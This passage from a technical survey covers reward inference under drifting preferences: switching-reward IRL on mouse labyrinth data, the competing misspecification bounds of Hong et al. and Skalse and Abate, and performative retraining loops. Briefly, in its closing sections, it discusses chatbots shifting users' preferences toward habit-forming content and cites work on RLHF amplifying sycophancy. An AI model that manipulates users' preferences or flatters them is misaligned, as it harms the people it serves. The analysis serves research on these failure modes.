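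This is encouraging, but the observers always knew β and the learner's starting beliefs, and the learners followed one of a few simple rules. Giles and Chan didn't test people, who may learn quite differently.

Later work tries to assume less about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) groups a small number of trips from different stages of learning, estimates a policy for each stage, and then trains a neural network to infer the reward from those policies. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose average regret shrinks to zero and learners who approach an optimal Boltzmann policy. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

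### Comparisons that allow for changing moods

Other methods let the reward itself change. They must restrict how it changes, because otherwise they could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person wanted each action when they took it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many rewards can produce the same behaviour even when the reward is fixed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a changing reward adds this ambiguity at every time step, and proposes looking for rewards that switch rarely or share a few features.

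*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) restricts the reward to a few "modes", or moods, a method that first appeared in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019). For example, a passenger in a self-driving car may prefer cooperative driving until another car cuts in, and then want to block the next one. In isolated comparisons, such changes of mood look like noise around a single reward.

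Bıyık therefore asks linked questions. The user watches an opening clip of a drive, chooses between two continuations, and then chooses between two continuations of the one they picked. Each mode has its own reward function, and a second function gives the appeal u of each mode after a given clip. With two modes and no restriction on switching,

P(competitive mode next) = σ(u(competitive) − u(cooperative)).

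If the last clip makes the competitive mode more appealing by 2, the user has a 0.88 probability of being in that mode for the next question. A Bayesian update then estimates the rewards and the switching rule together.

The method assumes that the developer knows the number of modes and the relevant features of a drive, that the mode stays constant within each question, and that the opening clip removes the effect of earlier questions. These assumptions suit moods that come and go within minutes, but not a lasting change of taste, which the next opening clip would not reset.

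### Changing rewards in mice

Neuroscientists have used recordings of mice in a labyrinth with 127 locations to test models in which rewards change. Two groups of ten mice explored it in the dark for seven hours, and only one group was thirsty and had a water port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few fixed "goal maps":

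r_t(s) = Σ α_k,t × u_k(s).

Each map u_k gives every location a value, and the weights α_k,t drift slowly in a random walk. For a trip of 20 time steps, using two maps reduces the number of unknowns from 2,540 to 294.

For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with reward at the water port and another with reward at the entrance, which the paper calls home. The port was the most valuable location when a mouse entered, but home became more valuable after about six seconds. For both groups of mice, the method predicted held-out trips better than two static methods did.

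Ashwood and colleagues had to select similar trips to get this result, because the weights in their model follow the same course on every trip. The selection removed roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse, when it was still learning the maze, so the data mostly exclude changes caused by learning. The method also needs more than a hundred trips.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that the reward switches suddenly. The animal has one of K fixed rewards at any moment, and the probability of switching to another depends only on the current one. The algorithm alternates between estimating which reward was active at each step and refitting each reward to the steps that probably belong to it.

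The first test used a simulated agent that headed for one corner of a grid and sometimes gave up and turned back, much like the corridor example. The single-reward fits failed in two ways. One method returned a blend of the two goals that was closer to the original goal, and another matched neither. With two rewards, the switching method came close to the best possible predictions. At their best setting, goal maps with drifting weights recovered the original goal even more accurately, but they did poorly on the second goal.

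On the labyrinth data, the switching method again predicted better than drifting weights. Zhu and colleagues conclude that animals' goals change in steps rather than smoothly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because on the simulated grid their method already did better when both methods used one reward, which they attribute to a better algorithm for fitting the model. In the labyrinth, though, adding rewards helped the switching method more, and a better algorithm alone doesn't obviously explain that.

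In such a model, learning can easily look like a change of goal. In another experiment, thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed from time to time. The fitted model had three "intentions", under which the mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time. The less successful ones became more common just after the correct spout changed. But the mice probably wanted water throughout and were learning where it was, in which case their reward never changed.

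### When switching depends on the past

SWIRL, introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), extends the switching model. The chance of a switch can depend on the animal's location, and the reward can depend on where the animal was before. For example, a mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by staying at a port that gives water at most once every 90 seconds.

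In a simulation with a home and a water source, all four switching models predicted behaviour better than a static fit, but only the one with both kinds of dependence recovered the rewards accurately. Allowing the reward to switch is therefore not enough to recover it accurately if the model of the switching is wrong.

In the labyrinth, SWIRL handled 500-step trips without selecting similar ones, and identified three modes (water, home and explore). In the explore mode, it inferred a reward of 0.4 for staying at the port and 1.0 for leaving, which fits the 90-second rule.

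Ke and colleagues also analysed recorded sequences of nine behaviours, such as grooming and running, from mice in an empty arena. The static fit had a held-out log-likelihood of −2.206, and the switching models did better. If that figure is a per-step average in natural logarithms, it is about the same as the score for guessing uniformly among the nine behaviours (−2.197). A well-fitted static reward should do better by matching the average frequency of each behaviour, so part of the switching models' gain may come from a weak baseline.

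The inferred rewards correlated with the mice's dopamine levels at 0.04 to 0.48, depending on the mode. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses random rewards instead of switching modes to model behaviour from the same experiment, and reports a correlation of about 0.3. The dopamine data therefore don't clearly favour switching modes over random rewards.

| Method | How the reward can change | What the researcher must supply |
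|---|---|---|
| Bıyık | jumps between modes, depending on the last clip | number of modes, possible switches, features |
| Ashwood and colleagues | slow drift in the weights of a few fixed maps | number of maps, many similar trips |
| Zhu and colleagues | jumps between fixed rewards, depending on the current one | number of rewards |
| Ke and colleagues | jumps between fixed rewards, depending also on location | number of rewards, length of relevant history |

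All four methods build the changing reward from a small set of fixed ones. This works well for thirst and tiredness, which recur on many trips, so each reward can be estimated from many recordings. But a person may develop a new taste only once, and no earlier recording will contain it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) avoids a fixed set by updating its estimate with a constant step size, much as Elo does, so it can follow jumps in the reward without modelling them. Like any estimate with a short memory, this one is noisy and lags behind the true reward.

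## Bounds on the error from a wrong model of human behaviour

A static fit assumes that one reward produced all the choices, so drift makes its behavioural model wrong even if each choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula for the preferences held at the time. Two papers on how far a wrong behavioural model distorts the inferred reward seem to reach opposite conclusions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that very small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. Neither paper considers changing preferences, but we can apply both results to drift because it is one way for a model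 to be wrong.

### A bound proportional to the model's error

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a list of parameters, θ. The person's true parameters are θ*, and the observer fits an assumed model by maximum likelihood and gets an estimate θ̂. Let D be the KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour to the behaviour that the assumed model predicts at θ*, averaged over the situations the person visits. The bound is

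expected squared distance between θ̂ and θ* ≤ (2/c) × D.

The constant c comes from strong log-concavity, the condition that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. When c is small, quite different rewards predict almost the same behaviour, so a small error in the model can shift the estimate a long way.

With unlimited data, θ̂ minimises the expected loss. If the loss has curvature of at least c, then moving from θ̂ to θ* raises it by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. The loss at any θ is the entropy of the behaviour plus the divergence at that θ, so the rise can't exceed D. The squared distance is therefore at most 2D/c.

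This derivation requires only the assumed model to be log-concave. The published proof also requires the person's true behaviour to be log-concave, which may not hold for choices pooled from a user whose preferences drift. It also treats one term as a KL divergence, although the actions in that term come from a different reward. This derivation is shorter and avoids both problems.

For a single reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, the curvature is σ(1 − σ), so c depends on how large a gap the observer allows. If all gaps lie between −2 and 2, c is 0.105. If they lie between −4 and 4, c is 0.018, and with no limit it is zero. Strong preferences are the difficult case because changing a choice probability from 0.98 to 0.99 moves the gap by 0.70, while changing it from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the gap by 0.04. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024)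 examines a related weakness, in which a small change in some choice probabilities greatly alters the model's predictions for other pairs.

Hong and colleagues require the loss for each action to curve in every direction. This condition fails when there are several features, because a single comparison can't provide separate information about every weight. The derivation only needs the average loss to curve in every direction. The average loss does so if the compared answers vary enough, but not if, for example, detailed answers always have exactly one more citation than brief ones.

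Log-concavity also requires that once an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter θ rises, it doesn't become more likely again as θ rises further. Hong and colleagues show that this natural-seeming condition can fail on a three-by-three grid. From the centre, moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who often sees the person move up can't tell which of the two ranges θ is in.

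Two further results bound D itself for specific biases. If the person is wrong about where their actions lead,

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − g)² × (largest error in the transition probabilities),

where g is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. A similar formula covers people who discount the future more heavily than the observer assumes. With five actions, rewards up to 4 and g = 0.98, the multiplier in the formula is 100,000, so an error of just 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives a limit of 1,000 on D. An observer who predicted all five actions with equal probability would never have a divergence above 1.61. The formulas therefore prove that the error disappears as the bias does, but the numbers they give are far too large to be useful.

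### A tiny difference that ruins the inference

Without the curvature condition, there is no such guarantee. Hong and colleagues prove this for continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any recorded dataset, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely. The squared error in the reward inferred from those actions is still more than half the largest possible.

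In one example, the action and θ are both numbers between 0 and 1. A low θ rewards actions near 0 and a high θ rewards actions near 1. The observer sees a single action, exactly 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, well under 0.1% of their choices fall inside it, so the model still describes their behaviour almost perfectly. At 1, however, the correct probability density is hundreds of millions of times higher for θ near 0 than for θ near 1. The true θ could therefore be at the opposite end of the range from the estimate.

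Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because it requires the bias to fall exactly on the recorded actions and those actions to be unrepresentative of what the person usually does. It also can't happen with many comparisons between two answers. If the true and predicted behaviour are close in KL divergence there, the choice probabilities are close too, and the difference can't be confined to a rare action. Drift is a different kind of error because it substantially changes common choices.

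### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues simulated people moving around three eight-by-four grids to find out how harmful ordinary biases are. The goal was worth 3 and a waypoint was worth 1. Lava squares trapped anyone who entered them, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The observer had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. An overconfident person heads for a distant, dangerous goal more often, so an observer can overestimate the goal's value.

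For both biases, a small divergence between true and assumed behaviour was associated with a small error in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the bias did, because the same mistaken belief changed behaviour more on one grid than on the others.

The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft, and others were only partly trained. The partly trained players stayed at the same stage of training throughout the record, so the experiment doesn't cover people who improve while the observer watches. Giles and Chan simulated such learners, and an observer who mistook a learner for an expert did little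 better than guessing.

In the last experiment, ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the assumed model of the players in steps from near-optimal play to the imitation policy, and the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

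This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. The error had to be small at the end, where the assumed model and the "true" behaviour were the same policy, so the experiment shows only that the error fell smoothly before that. The imitation policy also averages over ten people, much as a static fit averages over dates. In all the experiments, the unknown reward was a single number from a limited range. With many unknown weights, an error in the model can shift the estimate in more ways.

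### When two rewards count as close

Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be misleading whether it is large or small. Multiplying a reward by 100 gives a reward far from the original but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Changing the reward gap between two answers from +0.01 to −0.01 is a very small change, but it reverses their ranking.

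Skalse and Abate instead use a distance called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which compares how two rewards rank policies. Its calculation has three steps:

1. Remove the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking. One such part is a constant added to every option. Others move reward between earlier and later steps, or between the possible outcomes of an action, so that the effects cancel.
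2. Divide what remains by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance is the sine of half the angle between the standardised rewards. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Standardised rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart. The paper puts such pairs near 0.5, but that is the distance between a reward that gives all policies the same value and any reward that does not.

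The STARC distance between two rewards gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret from optimising one when the other is the true reward. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that some versions of the distance are less practical because they require evaluating policies. This can take almost as much computation as training a policy, and avoiding that computation is the main reason for comparing rewards directly.

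With only two answers, standardising keeps only the sign of the reward gap between them. In the running example, the static fit has a gap of 0.63. Its distance is 0 from both the earliest reward and the time average, and 1 from the current reward.

### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees a policy that the person's true model produced, and returns a reward that would produce the same policy under the assumed model. The assumed model is ε-robust to the true one if four conditions hold:

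- The reward that the observer returns is always within ε of the true reward.
- The same would be true if the assumed model were correct.
- The assumed model can reproduce every policy that the true one can produce.
- The two models are not identical.

The central theorem applies when any two rewards that produce the same policy are at distance 0, as under Boltzmann rationality. In that case, the assumed model is ε-robust if and only if the person always behaves exactly as the assumed model would with some reward within ε of their own.

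The proof is short. If the person behaves like the assumed model with a nearby reward, the observer recovers that reward or an equivalent one, which is within ε of the truth. Conversely, if the observer's answer is always within ε of the truth, then that answer is the nearby reward that explains the behaviour. The condition permits any error in β, since that only rescales the reward. The theorem doesn't cover observers who assume perfect optimality. Except in the simplest environments, they can't guarantee a small error even when that assumption is correct, because rewards with the same best policy may rank the other policies differently.

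Skalse and Abate's earlier paper has a similar theorem, but it only classifies two rewards as equivalent or not equivalent, so it can't distinguish small errors from large ones.

#### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer considers all possible rewards, no continuous model is robust to all sufficiently small differences in behaviour. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, as is the case for Boltzmann rationality. Under that model, reward gaps of +0.01 and −0.01 between two options give probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.4975 of choosing the first, so a change of half a percentage point in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. An observer estimating behaviour from a limited sample will make errors of that size even with the right model.

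Such a weak preference might not matter much, but the theorem shows that an observer can't exclude it just by considering only rewards of a certain length. The rewards (100.01, 100) and (100, 100.01) are equally long, but almost all of that length comes from a constant added to both entries, which doesn't affect choices.

A limit on the part that does affect choices would help, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. If every gap is at least 1 in size, choice probabilities are either above 0.73 or below 0.27, so an error of a few percentage points can't reverse the ranking.

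#### A slightly wrong discount factor

Suppose someone can walk straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a shop on the way. Under reward X, entering the shop is worth 1 and the walk home from it is worth 0. Under reward Y, entering is worth 37 and the walk home is worth −40. The person discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9, while the observer assumes 0.95.

| Reward | Value of stopping at 0.9 | Value of stopping at 0.95 |
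|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 37 − 36 = 1 | 37 − 38 = −1 |

The person behaves identically under X and Y, so the observer must return the same answer for both. But when the observer plans with a factor of 0.95, stopping is better under X and going home is better under Y. X and Y are at the maximum distance of 1, so any answer is at least 0.5 from one of them.

Skalse and Abate use this mechanism to prove that, for any ε below 0.5, no model with exponential discounting is ε-robust to any error in the discount factor, however small. The result requires only that actions sometimes affect what happens next, so it doesn't apply to a reward model for isolated comparisons between two answers.

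#### A slightly wrong picture of the world

The same happens if the observer is wrong about where actions lead. Suppose a person walks on a slippery grid, where an attempt to go right leads straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, the person behaves identically under both rewards. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

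A person who is still learning can also cause this error, because someone who gradually discovers that a floor isn't slippery acts on different beliefs at different times.

### Why the conclusions differ

Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate disagree partly about how to measure the distance between the true and inferred rewards. Suppose a person's reward gap is 2 but their β is half what the observer assumes, so the inferred gap is 1. The squared error used by Hong and colleagues is then 1, while the STARC distance used by Skalse and Abate is 0. If the true gap is +0.01 and the inferred gap is −0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1. STARC is the better measure for a developer who only ranks answers. For policy training with a moderate KL penalty, the size of the gap also matters, and STARC ignores it.

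The papers' results also cover different cases. The linear bound concerns behaviour under the true reward alone, averaged over the situations the person visits. ε-robustness must hold for every reward in the set, so a single counterexample is enough to rule it out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and suggest restricting the set to likely rewards if the observer has suitable prior knowledge. However, the restricted set must contain the true reward, which the observer may not be able to ensure.

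Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would identify the true reward uniquely. This excludes pairs such as X and Y in the shop example, under which the person behaves the same way. They regard this ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate reply that real data almost never identify a unique reward. The shop example shows that the two problems are hard to separate, because a wrong discount factor causes error through this ambiguity.

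The effect of a wrong discount factor also depends on the size of the rewards. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.9001, reversing a preference worth 1 would require a reward of more than 9,000 for entering the shop, almost cancelled by the cost of leaving. If no reward can exceed 10, the same error changes the value of stopping by at most 0.001, so it can reverse a preference only between options of nearly equal value. Hong and colleagues' formula for heavy discounters also multiplies the error in the discount factor by the largest reward. The two papers are consistent on this point because only one of them limits the rewards.

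Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity opaque and complain that it is left mostly unexamined. This is a little harsh, as Hong and colleagues give an intuition and a counterexample, but they don't establish how often the condition holds for people. They list it among their limitations and warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing.

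Some of Hong and colleagues' arguments apply to the later paper, though they wrote before it appeared. They chose to measure the distance between parameters because people infer rewards partly to use them in new environments. Some environment can always magnify a small disagreement between rewards, so no performance bound can hold in every environment. STARC avoids this by fixing the environment in advance. Hong and colleagues also object to their own adversarial example because nothing suggests that people behave so perversely, and the same objection applies to rewards like Y.

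Later papers don't always distinguish between the two positions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work by both groups as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle, although Hong and colleagues describe their overall message as optimistic.

### Restricted rewards and comparison data

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that restricting the rewards removes much of the danger. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights. The observer chooses which versions of an environment to watch the expert in, because a version with different dynamics can reveal parts of the reward that the others don't. If the expert departs from the assumed model, the guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. Villin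 and colleagues measure error by the performance of the resulting policy in each environment, so their result also avoids the objection to comparing parameters.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) gets a linear bound by adding curvature to the fitting method instead of assuming it in human behaviour. The curvature comes from a penalty on the reward, which ensures that a small error in the imitated policy causes at most a proportional error in the reward. However, this error is measured against the reward that the penalised method would find from perfect imitation, which may not be what the person wants.

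*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons using slightly wrong features. In simulations, more comparisons reduced the random error but not the error from the wrong features, which generally grew as the features became less accurate. A static fit to drifting preferences likewise has a random error that shrinks with more data and an error from assuming fixed preferences that remains.

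*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers people who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, so that β differs between pairs. The Bradley-Terry fit is correct up to scale if attention is equal across pairs, but otherwise it can rank answers wrongly even when most people prefer the better answer in every pair. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the log-odds in favour of the better answer are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C. When the pairs are equally common, the fit puts A about 0.27 above C and B about 0.33 above C, so it ranks B first. The STARC distance between the fitted and true rewards is 0.35.

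Drift in weak preferences can't cause this reversal. When all gaps are small, the pooled log-odds nearly equal the time-average gaps, and the fit recovers those averages. Drift makes the log-odds inconsistent only when some gaps are large.

Xing also measured how badly a single score per chatbot fits real votes. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, the log-odds were more inconsistent than chance would explain (p = 0.008). But the best fit lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and part of that was sampling noise. Xing notes that differences between prompts or voters could have caused the inconsistency. Changes over the months of voting could also have caused it.

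However, fitted rewards can get the direction of a preference wrong even when the loss of fit is small. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, two of each type. On average, the log-odds between the types favour one type, but the fitted rewards are higher for the other. One pair has a choice probability of 0.98, which strongly affects an average of log-odds but has much less effect on a fit that matches probabilities.

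Labellers may also hold wrong beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car drives well. The paper bounds the trained policy's loss by the gap between the labeller's beliefs about the system and the beliefs that would lead to the best policy. In its human study, simple interventions that changed participants' beliefs about the system also changed the preferences they gave. Labels could therefore drift as people learn what a chatbot can do, even if what they want from it stays the same.

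### Applying the bounds to drift

Both original papers assume one true reward, so we have to choose a reference date before applying them. We then treat the pooled choices as if they came from someone who had the reference reward throughout. The table does this for the running example, with gaps limited to between −2 and 2, so 2/c is 19.

| Reference reward | Divergence D | Largest error in the gap allowed by the linear bound | Actual error | STARC distance |
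|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest (+2) | 0.176 | 1.83 | 1.37 | 0 |
| Time average (+0.8) | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Current (−2) | 0.786 | 3.87 | 2.63 | 1 |

The bound for the time average guarantees that the fitted gap lies between 0.55 and 1.05, and the actual value is 0.63. The bound for the earliest reward guarantees little more than the right sign. The bound for the current reward is almost uninformative, because no two gaps in the allowed range are more than 4 apart. If gaps could range from −4 to 4, the limit on the error would rise to 9.4, above the largest possible error of 6.

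The additional error in Villin and colleagues depends on the same quantity. Their expert's objective includes a bonus for randomness, so for a single choice with β = 1, the expert's shortfall equals the KL divergence. Under the current reward, the pooled choices have a shortfall of 0.786, worse than the 0.434 from choosing at random.

The linear bound becomes useful for current preferences when less of the data is out of date. It guarantees the right sign if at most about a third of the comparisons come from before the reversal, although the fit has the right sign up to a half. Discounting older comparisons has the same effect. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, the comparisons from before the reversal carry 21% of the weight, D falls to 0.093, and the bound on the error is 1.33, compared with an actual error of 1.05.

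By Skalse and Abate's theorem, drift is harmless exactly when the pooled behaviour looks like that of a noisily rational agent pursuing a reward close to the one at the reference date. If all preferences only strengthen or weaken slightly, by the same factor, this condition holds almost exactly. In the corridor example, the pooled trips also look noisily rational, but the reward they fit values the café and the library equally. A good fit is therefore not enough, because the fitted reward must also be close to the reference reward.

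Gradual drift gives intermediate cases. Suppose a user's weights on two independent, equally varied features turn steadily through 90 degrees while the developer collects comparisons. By symmetry, the static fit points halfway between the initial and final weights. It is therefore 45 degrees from the final weights, at a STARC distance of 0.38. A turn of 20 degrees would give a distance of 0.09.

The sensitivity to small changes in behaviour matters more here than it would with fixed preferences, because drift pulls fitted gaps towards zero. If 51% of the comparisons in the running example came from before the reversal, the user would choose the detailed answer 50.8% of the time, and if 49% did, 49.2% of the time. This small change reverses the fitted ranking, although the user has a strong preference at every date. Skalse and Abate suggest that people are unlikely to have rewards very close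 to zero, but a static fit can easily produce such rewards.

A developer can't infer D from how well the static model fits, because with two answers the model always reproduces the pooled choices. Calculating D requires knowing the current reward, and a developer who knew it wouldn't need the bound.

The bound is more useful for planning. If a developer assumes that pooled choice probabilities differ from current ones by at most five percentage points, and that gaps stay between −2 and 2, then D is at most 0.024 and the fitted gap is within 0.67 of the current one. The developer could rely on the ranking of any two answers whose fitted gap is larger than 0.67, and collect new comparisons for the other pairs.

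## When the fitted system changes the preferences it is fitted to

When preferences change independently of the deployed system, new comparisons correct an outdated reward estimate. The estimate doesn't affect how preferences change, so a static fit converges to a kind of average of them over time. When the system itself changes preferences, the new comparisons also reflect its influence, so each estimate affects the data used to fit the next one. Repeated fitting can then converge only to a fixed point, an estimate that, when deployed, produces preferences that lead to the same estimate again.

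### A preference that depends on the estimate

Let x be the developer's current estimate of a user's reward gap in favour of detailed answers. A higher x makes the chatbot's answers more detailed, and the user gets used to the detail. The user's next gap is therefore 1 + kx, where k is the strength of the feedback and 1 is what the gap would be without the system.

Suppose k = 0.5 and the developer starts from an estimate of 0. Refitting on the newest data alone gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and each round halves the remaining distance to 2. At 2 the estimate stops moving, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Pooling the data from all rounds also makes the estimate converge to 2, but much more slowly.

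| Round | Estimate from the newest data | Estimate from all rounds pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 1.89 |

The last column averages the gaps directly. A Bradley-Terry fit would average choice probabilities instead, which changes the path but not the fixed point it reaches. Getting within 0.01 of the fixed point takes 8 rounds with the newest data and about 12,700 with pooling. Discounting old data, the usual remedy for outside drift, therefore speeds up convergence to the fixed point. It also discards the early comparisons, which are the only record of what the user wanted before the system had much effect.

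With k = 1 there is no fixed point, and refitting on the newest data gives estimates of 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. Pooling slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and the estimate reaches 5.2 after 100 rounds. With k = 1.5 there is a fixed point at −2, but every refit moves the estimate further from it. The feedback can also be negative, if the user tires of whatever the chatbot provides. At k = −1, refitting on the newest data alternates between 1 and 0 forever, whereas pooling settles on 0.5.

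At the fixed point with k = 0.5, the estimate is exactly right and the user's preference no longer changes. Yet the preference is twice what it would have been without the system.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the general version, in which the outcome is a stable part plus a multiple, k, of the deployed prediction. If k differs between items, the fixed point can rank them differently from the user's natural values. Suppose a user would naturally value news at 1 and celebrity gossip at 0.8, with k = 0.2 for news and 0.6 for gossip. The fixed points are 1.25 for news and 2 for gossip, so repeated fitting ends with gossip well ahead because it is more habit-forming.

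Hardt also shows that a penalty on large estimates can make retraining converge however strong the positive feedback is. Adding δx² to the squared error changes the fixed point to 1/(1 + δ − k). With k = 1.5 and δ = 1, the estimates converge to 2 instead of growing without limit. With k = δ = 0.5, they converge to 1, the preference the user would have had without the system. But the user's actual preference is then 1.5, because a chatbot trained on an estimate of 1 still influences the user.

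### More than one place to settle

A real chatbot's influence is limited because at most 100% of its answers can be detailed. Suppose the user's gap is 0.1 when half the answers are detailed, and ranges from −1.9 when none are to 2.1 when all are. If the reference model gives both kinds of answer equally often and the penalty weight τ is 0.5, repeated fitting has two stable outcomes, at gaps of 2.03 and −1.79. It converges to 2.03 if the first estimate is above −0.10, and to −1.79 if it is below.

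With 100 comparisons in the first round, sampling error alone would put the estimate below −0.10 about one time in six. In that case, a user who began with a slight taste for detail would end up strongly preferring brevity, even if all later data were perfect. When preferences drift for reasons outside the system, early sampling errors fade as data accumulate, but here they can determine which preference the user ends up with.

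*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model trained repeatedly on whichever of its own outputs users prefer, while the users' preferences move towards the model's average output. If every output has distinct features, the model can end up producing only one of them, and this can be any output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' preferences.

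In the main experiment, an image generator trained for 20 rounds on images chosen by a simulated user. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%, and the same happened with cats when the user preferred cats. This mostly shows that the process amplifies an existing preference. The simulated preference moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, and changing that rate mainly affected how fast the preference drifted.

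When real images from all ten categories made up 90% of each training set, the shares stayed nearly equal whichever category the user preferred at first. Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data always leads to the same outcome, whatever the starting point. But at the experiment's settings, their condition would allow only about one generated image in ten billion, so the theorem doesn't explain why the shares stayed nearly equal with 10% generated images. Whoever selects the outside data helps determine where preferences settle.

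A feedback loop can arise even when preferences stay fixed. Developers often collect comparisons of the current model's own answers, so each fit affects which answers people judge next. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that this loop alone can make training oscillate or diverge when preferences are cyclic, and collapse onto extreme policies when they are strongly ordered.

### Stable and optimal points

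*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let D(x) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters x. The theory distinguishes two kinds of solution:

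- A performatively stable point has the lowest expected loss on the data it produces itself, D(x), compared with other models tested on those same data. Retraining would return the same model.
- A performatively optimal point has the lowest expected loss when each model is tested on the data that it would produce.

One of the paper's examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 + x, the true probability is 0.7 + 0.25x. The stable point is x = 0.267, where the forecast and the true probability are both 76.7%. The optimal point is x = 0.4, where the forecast is 90% but the true probability is only 80%. The forecast is further from the true probability there, but it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170.

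"Optimal" here means only that the loss is low. If a developer minimised prediction error on human choices, the optimal model could be one that made people more predictable, whether or not that was good for them.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated fitting converges to a unique stable point if

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1.

Sensitivity is the most that the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Smoothness is the fastest that the slope of the loss can change, and curvature is the least that the loss curves upwards. For squared error, smoothness equals curvature, so the condition in the example above is that k is between −1 and 1. If the condition fails, retraining may not converge. The stable and optimal points are close together when sensitivity is low and curvature is high.

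Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show that plain retraining can miss the optimal point even for simple shifts in the data. Small samples make this worse. For the shifts they study, adding regularisation corrects both problems.

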